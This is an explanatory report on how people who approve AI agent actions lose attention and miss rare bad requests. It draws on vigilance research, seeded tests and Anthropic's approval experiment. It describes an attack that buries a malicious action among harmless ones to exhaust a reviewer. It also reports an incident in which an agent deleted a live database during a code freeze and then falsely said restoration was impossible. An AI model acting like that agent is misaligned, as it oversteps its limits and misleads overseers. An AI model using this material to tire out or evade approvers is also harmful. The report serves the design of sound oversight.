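# Attention, comprehension and fatigue standards for people who approve high-stakes AI agent actions

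## What an approver of AI agent actions is asked to do

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through software tools, such as paying an invoice through a company's bank connection. Organisations use agents to write and deploy code, process purchases and update records. Some of these actions can do serious damage, so the software around an agent often pauses at certain steps until a person, called the approver, consents. The approver receives an approval request, which is a message that shows the proposed action and asks for a yes or a no. Human oversight can also be a legal requirement, as it is for high-risk AI systems under European law. A standard for approvers would set out how closely they must look, how much they must understand, how rested they must be and how to check that they meet these requirements.

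### How a request reaches the approver

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts: a language model at the centre, instructions, memory, and tools that connect the model to other systems. The model cannot act on those systems directly. It produces a call naming a tool and its inputs, and a separate program carries out the call. Approval takes place after the model produces the call and before the program carries it out.

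Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, checks each call against its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's documentation. The program enforces these rules, so nothing in the model's instructions can loosen them. If the result is "ask", a small panel appears. In the documentation's example, it shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and four answers. Three of the answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce future questions, either by saving a rule for similar commands or by passing later reviews to a machine. The fourth answer is no. If the approver gives a reason for refusing, the agent continues and takes it into account. Refusing without a reason ends the agent's turn.

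Other designs require more than a click. In a survey of how developers manage agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe one framework in which the person can approve, edit or reject each call. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations require approvers to justify their decision in writing, whether they approve or reject the action.

Many requests no longer reach a person because an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions, handles them instead. Anthropic now turns one on by default in interactive Claude Code sessions, and OpenAI offers one in Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. If organisations follow that advice, human approvers will receive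 fewer but higher-stakes requests.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a furniture manufacturer runs an agent that reads incoming invoices, matches them to purchase orders and prepares bank transfers. Company policy requires a person to approve the first payment to any new supplier. On a Thursday afternoon the agent opens an email from Northgate Packaging with an invoice for $48,200. It finds a purchase order for the same amount, creates a supplier record, copies the bank details from the invoice and calls the payment tool. The tool holds the transfer, and a finance manager sees this:

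| Field | Content of the request |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay new supplier |
| Payee | Northgate Packaging, Columbus, Ohio |
| Amount | $48,200, invoice 1182 |
| Purchase order | 7731, amount matches |
| Account | Ending 4410, bank outside the United States |
| Agent's note | Bank details verified against invoice |
| Answers | Approve, edit, refuse |

The invoice is a forgery. Someone learned of a genuine order and billed for it before the real supplier did. Real thieves work this way. Business email compromise typically involves impersonating executives or trusted vendors, according to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech. It accounted for $3 billion of the 2025 losses listed by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre.

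The manager has to notice that an Ohio packaging firm banks abroad in order to refuse the request. That detail is on one of the request's seven lines, and the previous forty requests that day had nothing wrong with them.

Noticing details in the request is of little use to a manager who does not know what approval will do. The company may never recover a transfer of this kind once the recipient moves the money elsewhere. Approval also has an effect that the request does not show. After this payment, Northgate will no longer be a new supplier, so under company policy the next invoice to the same account will be paid without an approval request.

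The agent's note is true but worthless as evidence, because the agent checked the details against an invoice that the forger wrote. The manager needs a source that the forger could not have altered, such as a phone number in the signed contract. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, states the rule that the agent's own report is not evidence. The slides recount a 2025 incident in which an agent erased a live database during a code freeze and then reported that recovery was impossible, although the restore worked.

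Finally, the manager has to be free to refuse, even if the production line is waiting for cartons or a director complained last week about slow payments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when the risk calls for it. It argues that intervening takes both the understanding to see a problem and the power to act on it, and warns that without that power, people are made responsible for harm they cannot prevent. A manager who can see that the account is wrong but cannot hold up the payment is in that position.

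### Approving an action, approving a plan, watching an agent run

The finance manager approves or rejects one action, with the payee, account and amount fixed. UT Austin's slides describe how to keep the approval limited to that action. The software computes a digest, a short code that changes if any character of the request changes, and ties the approval to that code, the approver's identity and an expiry time (fifteen minutes in the example). It checks again just before execution. If someone has altered the account number after the approval, the approval lapses and the agent has to prepare a new request. The same approval cannot release a second payment.

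In plan approval, the agent might instead propose to pay the month's 63 outstanding invoices, oldest first, including those from new suppliers. A manager can judge whether that is sensible, and may judge it better than a stream of single payments, because the plan shows the purpose and order of the work. But the manager cannot see account 4410, because the agent has not opened that invoice yet. According to the slides, people commonly make the mistake of assuming that consent to a goal covers any reasonable way of reaching it, when the agent may discover the targets, values and recipients only as it works.

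An approver may be asked to approve a plan, either instead of approving later actions or before doing so. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user accepts. The options in Anthropic's documentation include accepting the plan and leaving the following steps to the automated reviewer, or accepting it and having a human check each edit. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor. Users seem more willing to challenge plans than single actions, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of single actions by Anthropic's count.

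In monitoring, the person watches an agent that is already running and steps in if something looks wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, in which the agent paused when the user became inactive or left the conversation. (The product is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page points users to a successor.) This design could establish that somebody was at the screen, but not that they were following what the agent did.

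If the person does nothing, a payment that needs approval waits, whereas a payment that is only monitored goes through. This makes approval safer, as long as the approver treats "yes" as a decision. When the approver clicks "yes" by reflex, the payment goes through unexamined, as it would under poor monitoring.

Some organisations also review agent actions afterwards. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, lets its agent close routine IT tickets alone and has a reviewer audit a cross-section every two weeks. Later review is reasonable for password resets, but it doesn't help once $48,200 has been sent abroad.

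### What makes an action high-stakes

An action is high-stakes if the harm it could cause is both serious and hard or impossible to undo. A $12 refund to the wrong customer may be impossible to recover, but the loss is too small to need a trained approver. Scrambling a draft budget isn't high-stakes either if the file can be restored from last night's backup.

IMDA's framework recommends human approval for a wider range of actions. It covers high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions as a separate category (including every outgoing email), unusual behaviour such as access to a system outside the agent's task, and any limits users set themselves. The drawback is that each added category sends more requests to the same person. UT Austin's slides grade actions more finely, according to their impact rather than how difficult they are to carry out. Reading files and editing a private copy need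 no approval. Sending email or deploying software needs a person's approval of the exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure.

Dayos also considers whether a person can realistically review each type of task at every step. About 30% of its tickets need an engineer's approval. The company keeps the agent away from the top 10%, which include production deployments and security changes, so these do not go to an approver.

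People can misjudge whether an action is reversible if they consider only the software. If an agent deletes an allergy from a patient's record, a technician can restore the entry in seconds, but nobody can undo a dose of the drug that a nurse gave after reading the record during the hour the entry was missing.

### Attention, comprehension and fitness for duty

A standard could separately govern an approver's attention, comprehension and fitness for duty. Attention means examining the request. Comprehension means understanding what the action will do and being able to tell a good action from a bad one. Fitness for duty means being in a state to do the work, which depends on sleep, hours worked and workload.

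An approver can pay attention to a request without understanding it. A new accounts clerk, for example, may read every line of the Northgate request twice and approve it, not knowing that a foreign account is a warning sign. IMDA gives a similar example from programming, where people who have an agent write their software may lack the expertise to judge the code.

A treasurer with twenty years' experience, back from a week's holiday, approves the same request during a phone call without looking at the account line. The treasurer is fit for duty and would have understood the problem at once after reading that line.

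An engineer in the seventeenth hour of a shift reads a database command slowly, sees that it names the live server and refuses it. The engineer paid attention and understood the command, but was still too tired to be fit for duty. Limits on hours exist because the engineer's next decision may be wrong, and they apply even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The clerk and the treasurer look identical from outside because both clicked "approve" on a fraudulent payment. OpenAI makes the same observation about coding agents, noting that users approve commands they do not fully understand and that the cause may be lack of expertise, fatigue or both. The remedies have little in common. Training would have helped the clerk but not the treasurer, and a rule on rest would have helped neither.

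Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate, whatever its cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. Unlike ordinary tiredness, it can affect a well-rested person by mid-morning, so a duty limit (a maximum time at work or at a post, or a minimum rest between periods of work) cannot prevent it alone.

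### What a 99% approval rate leaves open

Two numbers describe how well an approver, or an automated reviewer, separates bad requests from acceptable ones. The detection rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer refuses. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are bad and 990 acceptable, and five imaginary approvers:

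| Approver | Bad requests refused (of 10) | Acceptable requests refused (of 990) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Right half the time when refusing | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| Refuses 1% at random | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average | 1% | 1% | 99.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cautious | 9 | 50 | 90% | 5.1% | 94.1% |

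The first three have the same approval rate. One of them is perfect, and one is not reading the requests at all.

The reason is arithmetic. If b is the share of requests that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [b × d + (1 − b) × f].

If 1% of proposed actions should be rejected, an approver who catches all of them has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than an approver who catches none, assuming both have the same false alarm rate. A slight change in the false alarm rate could hide that difference.

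IMDA advises organisations to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and notes that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. But if only one request in a hundred is bad, a flawless approver will also reject only one in a hundred. The rate is therefore informative only if someone knows roughly how many requests were bad. If 50 of 1,000 requests were bad, an approver with a 99% approval rate would have rejected only ten requests, and so missed at least 40 bad ones.

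Demanding more refusals would not help either. The cautious approver in the table catches nine out of ten bad requests, but about five in six of that approver's refusals block legitimate work. Colleagues will notice the blocked work long before they notice the frauds the approver prevented, and the easiest way for the approver to stop their complaints is to refuse fewer requests.

A log of answers does not show which ten requests were bad, so an organisation has to find that out separately. It can trace what happened after each approval, though a well-hidden fraud may not surface for months. Or it can run seeded tests, placing harmless versions of known bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the approver refuses.

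## Laboratory experiments and models of attention to rare events

Psychologists have measured detection rates since the 1940s much as a seeded test does, by planting the signals themselves so they know how many there were. They have found that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement) and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Either effect could lead a finance manager to approve the forged Northgate invoice after forty good requests. The two effects have different remedies, though, and approving requests is much more like some laboratory tasks than others.

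### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which observers spent two hours watching a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps. They had to spot an occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep drop in accuracy over the first 30 minutes and a slower decline after that. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the work of tank crews, puts the first drop at about 10% and reports that across many later tasks the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

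Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Much shorter pauses also helped in a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, in which people watched a similar clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without pauses, they detected fewer clock signals as time went on and responded more slowly to the light. A 30-second pause every five minutes made both changes much smaller.

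Jenkins also noticed that, on average, people detected clock signals best when they were responding fastest to the light. A slow response can therefore come from a wandering mind as well as from careful reading. This is a problem for judging approvers by their dwell time, the time between the display of a request and the response to it.

The familiar curve is an average over many people. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual observers rarely follow it closely, so a half-hour limit based on the curve would come too late for some approvers and too early for others.

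### Unable to tell, or reluctant to object

An approver's detection rate can fall because the approver has become worse at telling bad requests from good ones, or because the approver has become more reluctant to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists adopted in the 1950s and 1960s, separates these with two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before objecting:

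d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose an approver starts the day by refusing 80% of bad requests and 5% of acceptable ones. That gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. By the afternoon the approver refuses only 56% of bad requests. If the approver now refuses 1% of acceptable requests, d′ is still about 2.5 and c has risen to 1.1. The approver can tell bad requests from acceptable ones as well as before but refuses less readily. If the approver still refuses 5% of acceptable requests, d′ has fallen to 1.8 and the approver has become worse at telling them apart. An organisation that runs seeded tests therefore needs to know how often each approver refuses acceptable requests as well as how often they refuse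 bad ones.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity causes the vigilance decrement. Most early studies found a stricter criterion and little or no loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of statistical noise. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. They concluded that people lose some sensitivity in many more situations than researchers had believed.

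The size of the loss of sensitivity depended on the task. When observers had to compare a sound or light with their memory of an earlier one, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, 60 events a minute. When the events were letters or digits and each display contained everything needed for the judgement, it rose from near zero to only 0.5. Reading a payment request is closer to judging letters and digits, and few approvers receive even five requests a minute. On these figures, loss of sensitivity should be a small part of an approver's problem.

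Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) doubted that even the sensitivity losses found in the laboratory were real. In an easy task, people raise so few false alarms that the false alarm rate can hardly fall. If they become stricter about what they report as a target, only their detection rate drops, which lowers their calculated sensitivity. To test this explanation, the researchers asked participants to spot words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in a few names of other creatures, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets with these tempting words, the loss of sensitivity disappeared, but participants still became stricter.

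Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research. McCarley and Yamani (2021), using a different method, found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. Another team applied that method to a larger dataset and found lapses but no good evidence of lower sensitivity. The stricter criterion has the most consistent support. This would mean that some approvers who miss bad requests late in a session could still recognise them but have become less inclined to reject them.

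### Rare targets in visual search

Even at the start of a session, people can miss targets because the targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images in an artificial baggage-screening task. When half of the images contained a target, searchers missed 7% of targets. When 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Targets turn up in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

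People are more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it is rare, even when targets as a whole are more common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, who worked on the study, compares this with mammography, where perhaps one scan in a hundred shows cancer but any single sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. A finance manager could face the same problem. If one request in a hundred is bad, a forged invoice with a foreign account may be one in a thousand, and a manager well practised at catching duplicate payments may still miss it.

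*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven methods that Wolfe's group then tried for reducing the effect, including having two people search together, forcing searchers to respond more slowly and mixing in other targets that were common. Only one method raised detection of the rare targets. It inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also raised false alarms. The failure of forced slowing counts against requiring a delay before the "approve" button becomes active, because a delay gives people time to look but doesn't change their expectation of finding nothing.

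Some misses may be motor errors. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), searchers can get into the habit of answering "absent" and press the key before they have finished looking. If approvers do this, a delay after the click would be more useful than one before it, because they could withdraw the approval while the software held the payment.

The bursts of frequent targets fit older results. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the share of displays that contained a signal from 2% to 36% and found that people reported more real signals, and more false ones, when signals were common. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare for both groups.

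It is less clear that adding known targets to real work improves detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) is more favorable to planted targets, but describes the effect as particularly stubborn. The 2025 study of motivation reduced the effect in other ways, through intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) and deliberately false feedback. An employer could hardly keep giving false feedback once approvers found out about it. The case for using seeded tests to measure detection is therefore stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

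### Monitoring automation that usually works

An approver may see a request only after both the agent and an automated reviewer have checked the agent's work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied people in a comparable position. Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand in a computer flight simulator while the computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The computer detected and fixed most of them, and the participants, who knew it was not completely reliable, had to catch the rest.

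For half of the participants, the computer's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The people with changing reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while those with constant reliability caught far fewer. Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistent automation had made people complacent, even when it was consistently poor. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

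*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a longer account of this research, covers two experiments with 40 people. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes and depended on having other work to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. A manager who approves payments while closing the month's accounts is more like the participants who also had to steer. Setting aside a time for approvals would at least remove the competing work.

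*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* identifies periodically returning control to the operator as another remedy. In a payments office, the manager might match every tenth invoice to its purchase order without the agent's help. To help keep the approver alert, seeded tests could also make the agent's reliability appear to vary without making it less reliable or putting money at risk.

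The automation in these experiments was much less reliable than most organisations would accept. Even at its best, the computer missed one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency might also limit performance with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this.

### Why attention declines, and what each explanation recommends

Four explanations are prominent, and each points to a different remedy.

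| Explanation | Why detection falls | What would help an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Sustained effort uses up a limited supply of attention | Rest and shorter sessions |
| Mind wandering | The task is too dull to hold attention | More varied or more demanding work |
| Habituation | The response to similar, repeated events weakens | Fewer requests, and risky ones that look different |
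| Rational saving of effort | Looking closely hardly ever pays off | Rewards, feedback and more frequent bad requests |

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that keeping watch is hard mental work and uses up attention faster than people can restore it. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) calls this the predominant explanation. In its favour, several studies found steeper declines in more demanding tasks, lack of sleep makes the decline worse, and rest at least partly restores performance. Mackworth's telephone call is harder to explain this way, because a call interrupts the watch but gives little rest.

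The call makes more sense if the problem is boredom. People report more thoughts unrelated to the task the longer they keep watch, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which a more engaging or varied task improved performance. Mind wandering may also explain the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the thoughts of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If so, a day of near-identical requests would be a bigger problem for an approver than a day of difficult ones.

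In the late 1960s, Jane Mackworth proposed that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on because of habituation, in which the brain responds less to each of a series of similar events in quick succession. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces a graph that fits this idea. Near the end of an 80-minute watch, people detected more signals when events came further apart, and brain responses to repeated sounds were also stronger with longer gaps. The two results came from separate experiments, one on sight and one on hearing, so the match is only suggestive. If habituation matters, an unusual request, such as a first payment to a foreign account, should look different from the requests before it.

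People may also stop looking closely because it is sensible to. On the opportunity-cost view, people constantly weigh, mostly without noticing, the benefit of staying on a task against other uses of their attention. In a related account, Craig (1978) proposed that people start a watch expecting too many signals and report too many, then cut back until their reports match the true rate. In data from 30 published studies, Craig found that this adjustment accounted for much of the shift toward a stricter criterion for reporting signals. An approver who learns that 99 requests in 100 are fine would make the same adjustment, becoming quicker and less troublesome to colleagues but also more likely to miss the one bad request.

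Experiments with rewards ought to separate these explanations, because a bonus should restore attention in someone who is bored or weighing whether the effort is worthwhile, but not in someone who is exhausted. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline, but Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which rewards improved performance only briefly. They also describe a theory that would fit both results, in which the brain keeps an energy reserve and uses it only when the task seems worth it.

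Studies from Mackworth onwards support using feedback to sustain attention, though it may not help everyone equally. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found that the benefit depended on a person's cognitive ability.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the cause of the vigilance decrement among the field's central questions, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes often operate at once. It would therefore be unwise to base a standard for approvers on only one cause. Breaks are a safer choice than most measures because they give a tired person rest and a bored person a change, but they don't make bad requests any less rare.

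### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If each request uses up some of the approver's attention, sending every action to a person may be less safe than sending some of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests have already come:

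r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

In this formula l is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number that the reviewer can handle without getting worse. Beyond C, reliability falls by the slope with each request until it reaches the minimum, r_min. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum at 0.2. With a capacity of 25:

- At 20 requests the reviewer is still within capacity, so r = 1.0 and the reviewer catches every dangerous action.
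- At 45 requests the reviewer is 20 over capacity, so r = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6.
- At 80 requests the reviewer is 55 over capacity. The sum gives 1 − 0.02 × 55 = −0.1, which is below the minimum, so r = 0.2.

Reliability reaches its minimum, a one-in-five chance of catching a dangerous action, at the 65th request. Turan's test set has 125 actions, so a reviewer who has to examine them all is at that minimum for almost half of them. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the program allowed them or the reviewer missed them.

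| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse at every capacity. Each harmless request moves all later requests one place down the queue, which lowers the reviewer's reliability on each of them by two percentage points until it reaches the minimum. If ten dangerous actions are waiting behind a harmless request in the part of the queue where reliability is still falling, that request reduces the expected number of catches by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Never showing the reviewer one dangerous action at the end of the queue would reduce it by the same amount.

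An attacker could exploit the same decline by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a program that sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the program sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time, because even the lower rate had worn the reviewer out.

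Turan acknowledges the model's limits. The benefit of sending fewer requests follows directly from the assumption that reliability falls as requests accumulate, and Turan did not fit the curve to real people. The formula also leaves out recovery, such as a night's sleep, so forty-five requests have the same effect in one morning as over a month. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is optimistic.

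Turan alone labeled which actions were dangerous. Three reviewers that Turan simulated with AI, each with a different attitude to risk, agreed only moderately on the same actions (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous. A perfect filter would send exactly those 83 to the reviewer. The safest shares in the table are close to 66%, so they are of little use as a guide for a payments office where one request in a hundred is bad.

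The model also leaves out the prevalence effect, which could make filtering either more or less useful. If 10 of 1,000 actions are bad and an automated reviewer allows 800 harmless ones, the human approver sees 200 requests, and the share that are bad rises from 1% to 5%. If the automated reviewer instead blocks the eight most obvious bad actions and passes on everything else, the approver sees 992 requests. Only two of them (0.2%) are bad, and those two are the hardest to recognise. Fewer bad actions reach the approver, but the approver is more likely to miss the ones that do.

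### From a radar watch to a queue of requests

Mackworth's observers couldn't pause the clock, so they missed any double jump that happened while they were looking away. An approval request usually stays on the screen until the approver answers, and the approver decides how long to spend on it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks, in which people look for brief signals, and medical screening, in which an image stays up until the expert moves on.

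The best evidence on this kind of work comes from breast screening in England. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 experts on the mammograms of more than a million women. Screening detected cancer in about 0.8% of the women. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The researchers counted how many women's images each expert had examined since the last gap of at least 20 minutes. Cancer detection did not fall as that count rose to 200, which took most experts more than two hours.

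The experts did call back fewer women for further tests as a session went on, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. An auditor who looked only at time per case might have concluded that they were getting careless. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts had adopted a stricter criterion, as laboratory observers do, but still detected as many cancers because they had been calling back so many women with minimal signs of cancer.

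A stricter criterion can do harm. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers detected also fell by 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. The Norwegian radiologists spent less time on each case, so speeding up may have done more harm. They may also have been using a criterion at which becoming stricter misses more cancers. An approver who already refuses only the most suspicious requests could be in that position, because they have few mistaken refusals left to eliminate.

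In one study of airport screening, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose when to stop found as many simulated threats as those who worked the usual 20 minutes. In an experiment with 22 screeners, detection declined over time only when bags came quickly. So the half-hour limit that Mackworth's results suggested does not necessarily apply to approvers who control their own pace. It may become relevant when a backlog forces them to work quickly.

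The prevalence effect applies more readily to approvers, because researchers found it in tasks where people make one decision at a time and the image stays up until they respond. An approver who is fresh and unhurried can still miss a bad request because bad requests are rare. However, a searcher looks for a shape, whereas the finance manager has to realise that an Ohio firm is unlikely to bank abroad and then phone someone to check. Mammography readers in the English programme must also examine at least 5,000 women's images a year, and two readers examine each case. Few approvers have that much practice or a second reader.

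Approval requests also tend to arrive during other work, unlike a batch of mammograms. This makes approvers more like the people in the flight simulator, who missed failures because they were also steering. Approvers may get worse as requests accumulate, as people did over 50 requests in an experiment described in the next section, but a clock test cannot show how quickly approvers would get worse.

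The vigilance experiments apply more directly to someone who monitors an agent while it runs, because that person must watch continuously for brief signals. Air traffic controllers do the same, and a later section covers their break rules.

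## Experiments and usage records of people approving AI agents' actions

Laboratory research suggests that approvers will miss rare bad requests, but it doesn't establish how many. Researchers have begun to measure this by having people supervise an AI agent whose actions include some they should refuse. In two of these experiments, people refused 13.6% and 59.6% of those actions. Anthropic has also published figures on what its users approve in ordinary work, but these are harder to interpret because nobody marked the bad requests in advance.

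### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission requests in a test environment, away from any real project. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring.

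Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers whose sessions ran past 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. Anthropic does not report the testers' false alarm rate, so it is unclear whether those who met the command late were worse at recognising danger or just more reluctant to refuse.

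Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the misses. If perfectly timed breaks had kept all the testers refusing at the early rate of 17%, the testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed about 874. Turan's model assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but even fresh testers missed most of the commands.

### Putting a person and an automated reviewer together

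Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and auto mode allowed it, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

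The person adds so little partly because the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught only 6. The commands that got past auto mode were probably harder for people to recognise too.

The result is much worse if the person can overrule the automated reviewer by approving a command, because all 800 commands in the lower left of the table then run. Claude Code partly guards against this with a classifier that never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside site. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action, so the user takes over just when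 the automated reviewer has repeatedly flagged problems.

The table covers only dangerous commands, so it leaves out the false alarms that a second check adds. Two reviewers in series block an acceptable action whenever either one objects. The table's results also come from testers who had to answer a stream of routine requests. An engineer who sees only five production changes a day might catch more than 6 in 116, but this experiment did not test this.

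### How far Anthropic's comparison can be trusted

The testers had no stake in the code, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might have read the command more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so it is hard to say whether the experiment made approvers look better or worse than they are. The testers' expertise is also uncertain, because Anthropic's article calls them professional testers while the caption to its chart calls them developers.

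Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In the same article, it reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The developer Simon Willison wrote the next day that asking people to approve every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

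An independent test from four months earlier was much less favourable to auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 instructions for managing software systems. Each instruction makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which things the agent may act on, how far the damage could spread or how risky the work is. For instance, a user might ask an agent to clear out old test servers without saying which ones count as old.

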